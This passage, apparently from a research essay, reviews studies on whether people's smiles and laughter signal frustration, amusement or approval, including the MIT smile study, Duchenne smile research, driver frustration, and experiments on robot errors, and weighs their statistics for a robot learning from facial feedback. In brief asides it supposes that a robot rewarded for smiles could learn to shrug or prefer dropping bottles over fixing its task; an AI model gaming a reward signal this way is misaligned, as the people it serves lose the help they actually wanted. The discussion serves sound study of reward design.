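They gave these numbers to four programs. The first, a support vector machine (SVM), looks for a boundary between two groups of examples. It received only averages over the whole smile, with no information about the order of events, and was right 85.3% of the time. A "dynamic" SVM, which received the pieces in order, reached 92.3%. The other two, a hidden Markov model and a hidden-state conditional random field, are both built for sequences, and they scored 82.4% and 79.4%.

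These results are weak evidence that the order of events matters. The plain SVM, which ignored order, beat both sequence models, and the dynamic SVM got only two or three more smiles right than the plain one. The dynamic SVM may also have benefited from information about how long each smile lasted. It needed inputs of equal length, so the researchers padded the shorter smiles with zeros, and the number of zeros indicates a smile's duration. Delighted smiles were nearly twice as long as frustrated ones.

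Ten people who knew nothing of the experiment's purpose watched the same 34 clips without sound. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. It seems fairer to say they were guessing at the frustrated smiles, since tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Hoque and colleagues call the 54% below chance because 59% of the clips showed frustration, but that baseline assumes the judges knew the proportion. Nine of the ten misjudged the same frustrated smile. On the related task of telling genuine smiles from posed ones, *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites accuracies of about 55% in some studies and 70% in others.

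People do respond to timing, however. Krumhuber and Kappas (2005), in *Moving Smiles*, generated Duchenne smiles on a computer and varied how long each took to appear, how long it held and how long it took to fade. How genuine the smiles looked to observers changed steadily with each duration. The program in the MIT study had an advantage over the judges, because it trained on the other clips with the correct answers attached and the judges had no training.

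The best program identified every frustrated smile and mislabelled about 9% of the delighted ones as frustrated, so its "frustrated" label would multiply the odds of frustration by about eleven. The human judges mislabelled 16% of the delighted smiles, and their "frustrated" label would multiply the odds by about three. The program would be very useful in a household robot if its accuracy carried over.

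There are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over:

- The sample is tiny. With 34 smiles, 31 correct answers make 91.2% and 32 make 94.1%, so the published 92.3% cannot be a simple count. If the true count was 31, the accuracy on similar smiles could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 97%.
- The researchers tested the program on one smile at a time after training it on the rest. At most 27 students supplied the 34 smiles, so for some smiles the training set included another from the same face. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test can be optimistic.
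- All the frustrated smiles came from people typing and all the delighted ones from people watching a video. A funny video keeps a viewer smiling, while a form interrupts with the next box to fill in. The program may have learned to distinguish typing from watching.
- It could answer only "frustrated" or "delighted". An embarrassed or polite smile would have ended up in one of those two groups.

The third problem would be serious for the owner of the dropped cup. A drop is over in a moment, so a laugh of real amusement could be as short as a frustrated smile, and the robot could mistake the laugh for annoyance. That might be the safer error here, but the robot would make the same mistake when she laughed briefly at something it did well.

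The timing and strength of smiles also varied from student to student. When Hoque and colleagues plotted individual students' smile scores as they spoke to the camera, a few smiled much more strongly when delighted than when frustrated, and several built up gradually to a peak when delighted. At least one smiled in much the same way in both states. The clear differences disappeared when the researchers averaged all the students' scores, which suggests that a robot would do better if it learned each person's habits.

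### Whether the cheek raise marks enjoyment

Counting only Duchenne smiles as approval might avoid this problem, and the original evidence for doing so is reasonable. In *The Duchenne smile*, Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990) filmed people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles, unlike other smiles, were more common during the pleasant films and were related to reports of positive emotion. The idea also rested on a belief about which facial muscles people can control. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* attributes to Frank and Ekman the estimate that only about 20% of people can control AU6 at will, whereas most can control AU12.

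Hoque and Picard printed eight photographs of smiling MIT students, four frustrated and four delighted, and wrote that anyone who took AU6 and AU12 together (a Duchenne smile) to mean delight would call all eight delighted. Twelve people tried to sort the photographs, and none got more than half right. The photographs were hand-picked, so they prove only that frustrated people sometimes make Duchenne smiles. Hoque and colleagues also cite a study of preschool children, who made more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded.

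In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) compared participants who smiled spontaneously at amusing material with others who posed a smile on request, and found similar proportions of Duchenne and non-Duchenne smiles in both groups. A study by Gunnery and colleagues had a slightly different result, though it compared only acted smiles. According to The Psychologist, 96 students acted out either real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, or fake pleasure, such as receiving an unwanted gift. Trained coders found Duchenne smiles in 31% of the real-pleasure cases and 24% of the fake-pleasure cases.

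Krumhuber and Manstead proposed that AU6 accompanies so many happy smiles because a strong smile tends to push up the cheeks, whatever the person feels. Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested this in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (2019), using 751 smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, improvised a silly song, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. Expert coders scored the strength of AU6 and AU12 in each video frame.

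On its own, AU6 predicted amusement, which was 0.22 standard deviations higher when AU6 was one standard deviation stronger. When Girard and colleagues compared smiles with equally strong AU12, that figure fell 64% to 0.08, and the range of plausible values included zero. AU12 kept a clear link with amusement, at 0.25. When they instead predicted AU6 from amusement, allowing for AU12 removed 79% of the link.

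In these data, a stronger cheek raise (AU6) still went with more amusement among the strongest smiles. But AU6, AU12 and the participant's sex together explained less than a third of the variation in amusement. Each participant also gave only one amusement rating per task, so a smile of relief at the end of the ice water task received the same score as a grimace in the middle.

Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) studied the same smiles again in a longer paper, also called *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*. They concluded that eye constriction carries some information about positive emotion, but that other features of the smile already provide this information and that the usefulness of eye constriction depends heavily on the situation. The most useful figures for a robot are in Spice (2021), *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*, a Carnegie Mellon University article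 on the work. Duchenne smiles made up 90% of the smiles when people reported positive emotion and 80% when they reported none.

Raised cheeks therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for positive emotion. If a robot starts with a 50% estimate that a smiling person is pleased, seeing raised cheeks should move that estimate to about 53%. Seeing no cheek raise should move it to about 33%, because non-Duchenne smiles were twice as common when people felt nothing positive. The absence of a cheek raise is more informative than its presence, but it was rare whether or not people felt something positive.

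Observers rely on the cheek raise more than these figures justify. Judges who watched the smiles tended to think that people who showed Duchenne smiles felt more positive emotion. *Observers Perceive the Duchenne Marker as Signaling Only Intensity for Sad Expressions* (2022) reports experiments in which eye constriction made smiles look more genuine but made sad faces look only sadder, not more genuine. A reaction mapping trained on observers' labels would also rely too much on the cheek raise.

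Some psychologists still defend the older view. Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, argue that the Duchenne smile evolved to show others that a person is generally happy, and that unhappy people find it hard to produce. Krumhuber and Kappas (2022), in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, re-examined the studies that Sheldon and colleagues had cited and judged most of the findings inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They argue that people often make Duchenne smiles deliberately and without positive feeling, and that researchers should study how these smiles affect the people who see them. Their article reports no new experiment, but the Girard figures support their claim that people often make these smiles without positive feeling, which is the point that matters for a robot.

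### Frustrated drivers

The web form was designed to frustrate people in a laboratory, so evidence from ordinary machines is valuable. In *Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild* (2016), Abdić, Fridman and colleagues studied people using the voice-controlled navigation in two production cars, a Chevrolet and a Volvo, on real roads. The drivers dictated addresses and cancelled routes while driving, then rated their frustration with the system from 1 to 10.

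The researchers selected 20 of the 80 drivers in a larger study and divided them into two balanced groups, "satisfied" (ratings from 1 to 3) and "frustrated" (ratings from 7 to 9). They left out drivers with ratings from 4 to 6. Satisfied drivers showed little emotion, while smiling was common among frustrated ones. The researchers suggest that drivers were partly entertained when the system misunderstood them. If so, they enjoyed the mistakes without approving of them.

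On the project page for *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild*, Abdić and colleagues show two drivers and ask which is frustrated. The driver who looks frustrated rated their own frustration 1, and the other rated theirs 9. The researchers warn that outside observers would probably label a smiling driver as not frustrated. An earlier project on drivers' voices similarly counted a "humored" state as a non-negative emotion.

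They trained a program on short video clips of the drivers' faces, recorded while the navigation system was speaking. It told frustrated from satisfied drivers with 81.2% accuracy from one clip, and 88.5% when it combined nine recordings of the driver's face or voice. Unlike the MIT group, they tested the program on drivers whose recordings they had not used in training, so the result is better evidence of how it would perform on new people. But the study covered only 20 drivers, all from the two ends of the scale, and a program in a real car would also have to handle the mildly annoyed drivers they left out.

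Smiling was the program's fifth most useful measurement, after the horizontal positions of the eyes and mouth and the tilt of the head. The ranking does not show whether a smile pointed to frustration or satisfaction. Every clip was labeled with the driver's overall rating, so a frustrated driver's smile counted as frustrated even when it followed a command that the system had understood perfectly. The study shows that annoyed drivers smile, but not that they smile more after the system's errors than after its successes.

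Frustration with something other than a machine can also raise the lip corners. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator study by Ihme and colleagues in which participants delivered parcels while traffic and red lights held them up. AU12 (raised lip corners) was among the mouth movements associated with frustration, along with tightened and pressed lips. Embarrassed and affiliative smiles also involve pressed lips, so pressed lips may help a program recognise a non-approving smile but not identify which kind it is.

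Ngo and colleagues' experiment comes closer to what a robot needs. Thirty people aged 18 to 84 sat in a simulated self-driving car and played a word game on a tablet. Occasionally they had to ask the car's assistant to play music or order food, or they received an alert about the drive. In each sequence the assistant behaved correctly twice and then did something unexpected. To cause frustration, it would not play the artist they wanted and kept tuning to channels such as the weather, repeatedly failed to place a food order, or repeated a false alert they couldn't switch off.

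Participants rated how unexpected, confusing and frustrating each interaction was, and Ngo and colleagues measured their faces with OpenFace. Because the same person reacted to both correct and faulty behaviour, a researcher could calculate a likelihood ratio for each type of failure. But the correct responses always came first, so people might smile less at the later failures because the novelty had worn off, or more because they had grown comfortable with the assistant.

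## Smiles and laughter in 578 recorded robot errors

People in the frustration studies were using a web form or a voice system in a car, whereas those in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) were face to face with a robot when it made a mistake. The researchers, at the University of Salzburg, reviewed recordings of five earlier experiments in Germany and Austria, identified unstaged mistakes, and noted what people did with their faces, voices and bodies.

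### The robots and their mistakes

The 201 videos show four kinds of task:

- Customers walked up to a robot bartender, alone or in groups, and ordered a drink. The robot had two industrial arms and a head that could talk, smile and frown. Two of the five experiments used this task, and they supplied 129 of the videos.
- One person at a time built objects from a wooden toy construction set with the same robot, which handed over the parts (34 videos).
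- A wheeled robot with a humanlike head approached pedestrians and asked them for directions (27 videos).
- People taught a small humanoid robot to pick up an object and put it down by moving its body with their hands (11 videos).

The videos feature 137 people, 94 of them men. Giuliani and colleagues kept only videos that contained at least one error situation, meaning a stretch of interaction in which the robot broke a social rule or failed technically. They found 578 error situations, which lasted 18 seconds on average but varied widely in length.

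In 427 of the 578 situations, the robot violated a social norm. For example, it asked for directions again after the pedestrian had given them, or did not look at the person it was talking to. The other 151 were technical failures, such as losing hold of an object while grasping it.

Two coders marked the error situations independently. Where their markings for a video overlapped by less than 75%, they watched it again and agreed on a common version. One tended to think like an engineer and the other like a bystander. If the robot said it had not understood, the engineer thought its speech recognition had failed, while the bystander thought that people often ask each other to repeat things. They also disagreed about when an error began. When the bartender reached for the wrong bottle, one coder marked the start as soon as the hand moved, and the other waited until the mistake was obvious.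 They eventually agreed to code from the participant's viewpoint, so that an error began when the participant could see it coming.

The rule is sensible, but the coders still had to guess what the participant thought. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on human–robot interaction, defines errors as "actions not as intended" and leaves the judgement to the people with a stake in the result. A customer who does not mind repeating his order has experienced an error situation but perhaps not an undesired action. Giuliani and colleagues also report checking agreement between coders only for the error situations, not for the smiles within them.

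### How often people smiled

The coders noted 314 smiles, 98 audible laughs, 124 grimaces and 46 raised eyebrows during behaviour they had classed as wrong. Grimaces included pouting and looks of concern. A program that scored +1 for each smile and −1 for each grimace would have given the robots a net reward of 190 for these mistakes.

One person could smile several times while the robot kept failing, so the 314 smiles may have come from fewer than 314 situations. At most, 54% of the situations contained a smile. The published averages and standard deviations also give a minimum. The share of situations with a smile can't be lower than m²/(m² + s²), where m is the average number of smiles per situation and s is the standard deviation. This gives at least 18% for norm violations and 31% for technical failures, or a little over a fifth of all the situations. Even the maximum is well below the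 90% of students who smiled after the web form.

People laughed in about 60 of the 578 situations, or 10%, a figure worked out from the published statistics. When the experimenter was out of sight, the average and standard deviation match a single laugh in 158 situations. Given that, the test statistic for the comparison with a visible experimenter fits only if 59 of the other 420 situations contained a laugh. A few of the robot errors made people laugh repeatedly.

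Giuliani and colleagues compared the situations in three ways:

| Situation | Number | Smiles per situation | Laughs per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 151 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Social norm violation | 427 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Experimenter visible | 420 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Experimenter hidden | 158 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Group with the robot | 257 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| One person with the robot | 321 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

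All six differences are statistically significant, but they are less certain than the tests make them look. The tests treat the 578 situations as independent, although they came from 137 people and a cheerful person could appear many times. The researchers also tested many other signals and published only the significant results. The weakest result, a difference in how people smiled when the experimenter was visible rather than hidden (p = 0.03), could easily be due to chance.

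### Technical failures and broken social rules

Technical failures drew 50% more smiles than norm violations and about three times as many laughs. On the same reconstruction as before, somebody laughed in about 19% of technical failures and 7% of norm violations. The difference in smiles is real but modest. A randomly chosen technical failure has more smiles than a randomly chosen norm violation about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

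A robot bartender that learned only from smiles would rate dropping a bottle as better than asking for the same order twice. Its customers might well disagree, since repeating an order takes a few seconds, while a dropped bottle means losing the drink.

The two kinds of error also require different things of people. When the robot misunderstands an order, the customer has to repeat it, and people did say more sentences about the task during norm violations. It is hard to smile broadly while speaking. When the robot drops something, the customer has nothing to say to it. During technical failures, people looked at the experimenter twice as often as during norm violations (0.54 and 0.27 looks per situation) and commented more to others in their group. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that people recognised a purely technical fault, stopped trying to fix it by talking to the robot, and looked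 to somebody in charge for guidance. The additional smiles may also have been meant for the experimenter, but the published counts do not show which way people were facing when they smiled.

Giuliani and colleagues counted 1,279 head movements, far more than smiles. Most of these movements were looks at the robot, the experimenter, a companion or an object. They advise robot builders to add modules that recognise head movements. *Head and shoulders*, a later paper by Trung, Giuliani and colleagues, describes a program that detects errors from how people move their heads and shoulders.

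*Detecting Interaction Failures through Emotional Feedback and Robot Context* (Loureiro, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, measured reaction times in the same videos and found that people reacted faster to technical failures but showed more signals overall during norm violations. A robot that measured only how much people reacted would therefore judge norm violations to be the more noticeable errors, while one that measured only smiles would pick technical failures.

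### Whose company matters

People laughed and smiled more when other people were there, as Fridlund's account predicts. Participants used fewer nonverbal signals when only the robot could see them, and Giuliani and colleagues conclude that they apparently did not regard it as a partner that could understand a smile.

However, the comparison between a visible and a hidden experimenter is also a comparison between different tasks. Only the assembly task kept the experimenter hidden throughout, behind a wall of posters. In that task, each participant worked alone with the robot at a table full of parts, whereas the bartender's customers stood at a bar and often came in groups. Anything that made the assembly task less amusing would look like an effect of hiding the experimenter.

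The published averages make it possible to partly separate the effect of seeing the experimenter from the effect of having companions. In the 158 situations with a hidden experimenter, nobody looked at or spoke to a companion, so these participants were almost certainly all alone with the robot. That leaves 163 situations in which a person without companions could see the experimenter. Based on the averages for all single users, these people smiled about 0.33 times per situation, compared with 0.41 when the experimenter was hidden. People who could see the experimenter therefore did not smile more, and may have smiled slightly less, but they laughed more, about 0.09 times per situation compared with 0.01.

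Companions therefore seem to account for the additional smiling, while even an experimenter's presence may encourage people to laugh aloud. This fits Provine's observation that laughter nearly disappears without an audience. But the tasks differed, and Giuliani and colleagues do not say whether the coders counted everybody's smiles in a group or only one person's. Counting two faces could roughly double the smiles, which would be enough to explain the difference between groups and single users (0.71 and 0.37), but not a sixfold difference in laughter.

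The robot's own behaviour can also make people smile. Giuliani and colleagues cite an experiment by Carter and colleagues in which people threw a ball to a humanoid robot. People smiled more when the robot reacted socially to missing the ball, for instance by shrugging its shoulders. Shrugging did not improve its catching, so a robot rewarded for smiles could learn to shrug instead of learning to catch.

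### The customer who stopped smiling

Giuliani and colleagues describe a customer of the robot bartender who had already ordered and was watching another member of his group try to order. The robot did not understand the order and kept asking for it. The customer smiled repeatedly, sometimes laughed aloud, and looked back and forth between his companion and the robot. When the experimenter announced that there was an error in the system, the customer stopped smiling and kept his eyes on the experimenter, although the robot went on asking for the order.

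For Giuliani and colleagues, this episode shows a person's behaviour changing within seconds as a norm violation becomes a technical failure. It fits poorly with their general result, because people smiled more during technical failures across all the videos, while this customer stopped smiling once he learned that the failure was technical. The announcement changed his understanding of the situation from a comic misunderstanding between a friend and a stubborn barman to a wait for somebody to fix a machine.

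Frustration is a poor explanation for his smiles. The robot was just as unhelpful after the announcement, so a frustrated customer should have kept smiling or smiled more. The order it was getting wrong also wasn't his. Amusement explains the change better, as does sharing the joke with his friend. One customer cannot settle the question, but his case is a clear problem for a reaction mapping, which would have given the robot different rewards for the same undesired behavior before and after the announcement.

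### Whether the smiles showed frustration

Giuliani and colleagues nevertheless lean towards frustration to explain smiling in general. They cite the web-form experiment and suggest that participants in their own videos were also frustrated, more so during technical failures, but acknowledge that they didn't have participants' own reports of how they felt. Concluding from the smiles that people were frustrated is the reverse inference that Barrett and colleagues warn against.

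Most participants in the experiments were less likely to be frustrated than the students, whom the form had blamed for being slow. The bartender's customers had only agreed to order a drink from a robot, and little depended on whether they got it. Some participants probably did feel strain. Giuliani and colleagues often saw people stand still at the start of an error, and they interpret this "freezing" as a response to stress caused by the error and the experimenter's presence. People also freeze when they are concentrating or waiting to see what happens next. In either case, a robot that checked for feedback in the first seconds after its mistake might find none.

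Some smiles may also come from embarrassment, because people sometimes blame themselves for a robot's mistakes. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (Förster, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report, describes an experiment in which a person played a laundry-sorting robot that sometimes made mistakes. One participant gave clear instructions, watched the "robot" get them wrong and said, "Okay, I'm doing this wrong."

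At the same workshop, Vladislav Maraev proposed that laughter can be a sign of trouble in conversations with machines. In his invented example, a customer orders a vegan bean burger, the system asks whether she wants a vegan beef burger, and she answers with a laugh that means no. The example does not show how often this happens, but it fits well with speech recognition errors, which caused many of the norm violations in the Salzburg videos.

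A questionnaire after each error could have distinguished amusement from frustration, but it would have interrupted the interaction. Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat social cues as signals that may correlate with a robot's failures, without interpreting each cue, because many things besides the failure affect them. If customers smile more after mistakes, a robot could use smiles to help detect its mistakes without determining whether a customer is amused or frustrated. Establishing that pattern would also require recordings of the robot's successes for comparison.

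### The missing comparison

Giuliani and colleagues coded only the error situations, so their counts give no likelihood ratio.

The 272 interactions lasted 108 seconds on average, or about 29,500 seconds in total. Only the error situations were coded, and they took up about 10,600 seconds, or 36%. During errors, the coders noted a smile every 34 seconds. If they had also coded the remaining 18,900 seconds and people had smiled at the same rate, they would have found about 560 more smiles, and the likelihood ratio would be about one. If they had found only 100 more, a smile would have been a strong sign of an error.

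The rate was probably not close to zero, because many people find a robot novel and entertaining even when it works. In *Human Smile Distinguishes between Collaborative and Solitary Tasks*, people instructed a robot to help them assemble a wooden toolbox, and they smiled more while interacting with the robot than while assembling the box. Interaction alone was enough to increase smiling, so a robot that treated smiles as a sign of error would often detect errors it had not made.

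The same group later collected recordings that included error-free robot behaviour. Cahya, Ramakrishnan and Giuliani (2019), in *Static and temporal differences in social signals between error-free and erroneous situations*, had 50 people work with a robot programmed to make mistakes. According to Loureiro, the robot first asked each participant five questions, then gave step-by-step instructions in one assembly task. In another, the participant had to ask it for the parts missing from a plan.

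Förster and colleagues report that the group's second collection has 1,200 videos with 600 errors. That is an average of 24 videos and 12 errors for each of the 50 participants, so the collection may have been evenly split between errors and good behaviour.

Cahya and colleagues used OpenFace, rather than coding by eye, to record 17 action units, head position and gaze direction in these videos. People showed more facial expressions during errors than during error-free stretches, and the expressions lasted longer. They also moved their heads more, shifted their gaze more often, and spent more time looking at the robot and the table and less time looking at the objects they were working with. The 2015 study lacked this comparison with error-free stretches.

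The study does not establish that people smiled more during errors. Its main result covers facial expressions as a whole, so frowns, raised eyebrows and smiles all add to the total. The more specific evidence points away from smiling. Loureiro reports that Cahya and colleagues linked the most important action units to fear and surprise, and neither textbook expression includes AU12, the action unit associated with smiling. Surprise is also an expected reaction when a robot suddenly does the wrong thing, though smiles may have increased as well.

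Even a higher AU12 count would not necessarily mean more smiling, because speaking also moves the mouth and people who have to correct a robot may speak more. A program that measures action units frame by frame can count some of that movement as expression, whereas a human coder would hear the person talking. However, the program applies the same standard to errors and to good behaviour, while a coder who has just seen the robot fail may look harder for a reaction.

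In *Human's Social Signals during Error Situations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ramachandran (2020) hand-coded the reactions of 50 people, apparently the same participants. The errors were 200 norm violations, 200 execution errors (the robot started the right action but failed to complete it) and 200 planning errors (it successfully carried out the wrong action). People showed the most signals during planning errors. A robot that brings a plate instead of a cup should therefore get more of a reaction than one that drops the cup, but Ramachandran does not say in his summary whether the additional signals were smiles.

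He also compared the signals with the error types for each participant separately and found that each person reacted in their own way, as the MIT students did. If one person smiles mostly at mistakes and another mostly at successes, their combined data could give a likelihood ratio of one.

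## Two experiments in which robots were made to fail

Nobody asked the people in the Salzburg videos how they felt about the robots' mistakes, so their smiles could have come from frustration, amusement or something else. Researchers who program the mistakes can compare a robot that fails often with one that seldom or never fails, and can question people afterwards. Two experiments did this, and their results seem to conflict. In Weidemann and Rußwinkel's *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction* (2021), people smiled more and rated the robots lower when errors were frequent. In *To err is robot* (2017), by Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, people liked a faulty robot better than a flawless one.

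### Handing balls to Pepper and Panda

Weidemann and Rußwinkel recruited 30 people aged 18 to 35 in Berlin. Each person worked with two robots, a humanoid called Pepper and a robotic arm called Panda, in random order. Participants handed the robot yellow and blue balls one at a time and used words and gestures to make it drop each ball into the basket of the same colour. They had to find out by trial and error which words and gestures each robot responded to. Curtains hid them from other people, including the experimenter who secretly controlled the robot.

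Each task had up to 11 handovers, or trials. The robots failed in nine trials for the high-error group of participants and in two for the low-error group. Each faulty trial contained two or three errors, so the high-error group experienced 18 to 27 errors per robot and the low-error group four to six. In each error, the gripper stayed open, stayed closed, or took the ball and dropped it.

After each task, participants rated their frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the researchers converted the ratings to a percentage scale. The high-error group's ratings were about 32 points higher after both tasks. The errors clearly frustrated people, though the true difference could plausibly be from about 15 to 50 points.

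Weidemann and Rußwinkel then searched the videos for reactions to the errors and were surprised to find mainly smiles and laughter. They measured the differences between the groups with r, an effect size for which 0.3 counts as medium and 0.5 as large. In the first task, the high-error group smiled more (r = 0.48) and laughed more (r = 0.51). In the second task, r was 0.45 for laughing, and smiling is not listed among the significant differences.

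The researchers recorded only whether each person smiled and whether they laughed at any point in a task, so a difference between group averages is a difference in the share of people who did. Judging by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, the share who smiled during the first task was about 48 percentage points higher in the high-error group. The share who laughed was about 50 points higher in the first task and 43 points higher in the second.

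### More errors, more chances to smile

The high-error group had more than four times as many faulty trials in which to smile, and a participant who smiled even once was counted as having smiled. If everybody had a 15% chance of smiling in each faulty trial, however frustrated they were, the chance of smiling at least once in n faulty trials would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 28% for two trials and 77% for nine. That gap of 49 points is almost exactly what the researchers found in the first task. A 10% chance of laughing in each faulty trial would produce a gap of 42 points, close to the result for laughter in the second task.

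This doesn't prove that frustration had no effect, because people's readiness to smile may have changed as the failures mounted. The videos of trial 4 could help settle the question. The robots failed in that trial for both groups, but the high-error group had already seen failures in trials 2 and 3, while the low-error group had seen none. If frustration makes people smile, the high-error group should have smiled more than the low-error group in trial 4.

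Comparing periods of different lengths can also hide a difference in how often people smile. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People smiled in response to 60% of the robot's 43 errors, and they smiled at some point outside the errors in 62% of the 39 interactions. A likelihood ratio from these figures would be about one. However, the first reaction to an error lasted 9.5 seconds on average, while an interaction lasted more than five minutes, so people probably smiled considerably more often per second in response to errors.

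Frustration ratings from the ball experiment allow a more direct test. If frustration produced the smiles, the most frustrated people should have smiled most. Weidemann and Rußwinkel correlated these ratings with the reactions in the videos. Among other reactions, frustration correlated with eye-rolling (r = 0.37) and mouth-twisting (0.40) after the first task, and with head-shaking (0.46) after the second. Their table of correlations does not list smiling or laughing, but they write in their discussion that both were reflected in the correlation results. The table supports this only for facial expressions taken together (0.48 and 0.45), which also include eye-rolling and mouth-twisting.

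With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the table could omit a weaker link between frustration and smiling. Some link should exist, because the high-error group was both more frustrated and more likely to smile. Group membership correlated at about 0.62 with frustration and 0.48 with smiling in the first task. If nothing else connected frustration to smiling, their correlation would be about 0.62 × 0.48, or 0.30. If the more frustrated people within each group had also smiled more, the correlation would have been higher and might have appeared in the table. Its absence is therefore mild evidence that errors caused frustration and smiles separately.

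Weidemann and Rußwinkel chose mechanical errors partly because they thought the Salzburg videos showed that technical failures frustrate people more than broken social rules do. The Berlin ratings provide evidence of frustration, which the Salzburg videos did not, but they do not show that the smiles expressed frustration.

Embarrassment may account for some of the smiles. When a handover failed, the hidden operator entered the participant's instruction as wrong, and the robot normally showed a red lamp after a wrong instruction. If the lamp also turned red after these failures, some participants may have thought the mistake was theirs. The presence of other people is a less likely explanation, since these participants laughed behind curtains, whereas people in the Salzburg videos hardly ever laughed when the experimenter was hidden. The participants behind the curtains may still have treated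 the robot as company, or remembered the cameras.

The type of error also affected what people did. When the gripper stayed open or closed, people more often tried to correct the error, for instance with a gesture or by offering a ball of the other colour. When the robot accepted the ball and then dropped it, they could not see what had gone wrong and reacted only with their faces. Similarly, the owner of the dropped cup can't correct a drop that has already happened, so her face may be the only feedback the robot gets.

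Despite all this smiling, the high-error group rated both robots lower. On a scale from one to six, they scored Pepper about 1.9 points lower for ease of use after the first task, and Panda about 1.4 points lower. After the second task, they found Pepper about 1.3 points less pleasant to use, and Panda about 2.1 points less. Only about 15 people had used each robot at each stage, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the high-error group's ratings were lower in all four comparisons.

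### A faulty robot that people liked

Mirnig and colleagues, who had also worked on the Salzburg videos, used NAO, a small humanoid robot that stood on a desk. A researcher behind a bookshelf controlled it. The 45 participants were mostly students with no experience of robots. NAO interviewed each person for about four minutes and then set them LEGO building tasks for about eight minutes. It made eight mistakes with each of 21 participants and none with the other 24.

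Four of the mistakes broke social norms. NAO interrupted an answer after 2.5 seconds, fell silent for 15 seconds once in each part of the session, and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four were technical failures. The robot stopped in the middle of a word, repeated a question six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", and failed to grasp a board that the participant held out.

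The researchers coded reactions to the faulty NAO from the 19 participants whose recordings survived. People reacted visibly or audibly in 122 of the 152 error situations. The coder counted 59 smiles, laughs and giggles, so at most 39% of the errors drew one. These were about as common after broken social norms (29) as after technical failures (30), unlike in the earlier videos. Frowns and other facial expressions were more common after technical failures (17) than after broken social norms (6).

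One person did all the coding and left out reactions directed at the researchers, which may have lowered the count of smiles. People sometimes smile when a researcher steps in rather than when the robot fails. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes a tic-tac-toe game in which a robot failed to pick up a ball and reached towards the board with an empty hand. The researcher adjusted the ball, and the player began to smile more than four seconds after the failed grasp.

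Mirnig and colleagues did not code the error-free sessions, so their experiment can't provide a likelihood ratio either. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) compares error situations with error-free behaviour, and its participants laughed more often in the error situations.

After the LEGO tasks, participants rated NAO on questionnaire scales from one to five. The faulty robot scored 4.30 for likability and the flawless one 3.93, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had met the faulty robot would have given the higher likability rating about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. Ratings of the robot's intelligence did not differ significantly between the groups.

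Based on a finding in psychology called the pratfall effect, the researchers had predicted that people would like the faulty robot better. Elliot Aronson and colleagues proposed in 1966 that people who seem superior become more attractive when they blunder, because the blunder makes them seem more human. Participants did like the faulty robot better, but their ratings did not fit this explanation. NAO's average score for human-likeness was lower when it made mistakes (1.97 against 2.33), though this difference could be due to chance.

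Amusement is a simpler explanation. When a researcher asked people what they had thought of the mistakes, ten gave positive answers, such as that the mistakes were funny, and one said that the mistakes did not make the robot less likeable. Seven gave negative answers, such as that the mistakes were confusing. When asked what they would change about the interaction, seven people wanted the faults fixed, which they could want even if they liked the robot.

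### Whether people usually like faulty robots better

Some other studies agree with Mirnig and colleagues, who cite an experiment by Ragni and colleagues (2016) in which people competed with a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed the interaction more when the robot made errors, although they rated it less competent, reliable and intelligent, and performed worse themselves. *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* describes teenagers controlling simple robots. When one robot said "Wow, wow, wow, wow" because its operator had pressed a key too many times, the operator and both onlookers smiled and laughed. They seemed to enjoy the mistake, and in many cases repeated errors did not put the teenagers off.

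In other studies, failures did not make people like the machine more. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), people built objects with a robot that malfunctioned often in one phase of the session, and their ratings of its likability did not change significantly. The robot offered ways to recover from its malfunctions and finished the task, which may have softened their judgement. In *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) summarise an experiment by Jorge and colleagues in which people worked with an automated system on a simulated house move. When the system failed, they trusted and liked it less.

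*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent contradiction. In its two experiments, 30 engineering students used a robotic arm that fetched coloured cubes, and another 29 used a wheeled robot that visited rooms to find the letters of a word. Each student tried four versions of their robot, which was polite or strict, and correct or faulty, in every combination. When faulty, the arm fetched the wrong cube and the wheeled robot visited the wrong room.

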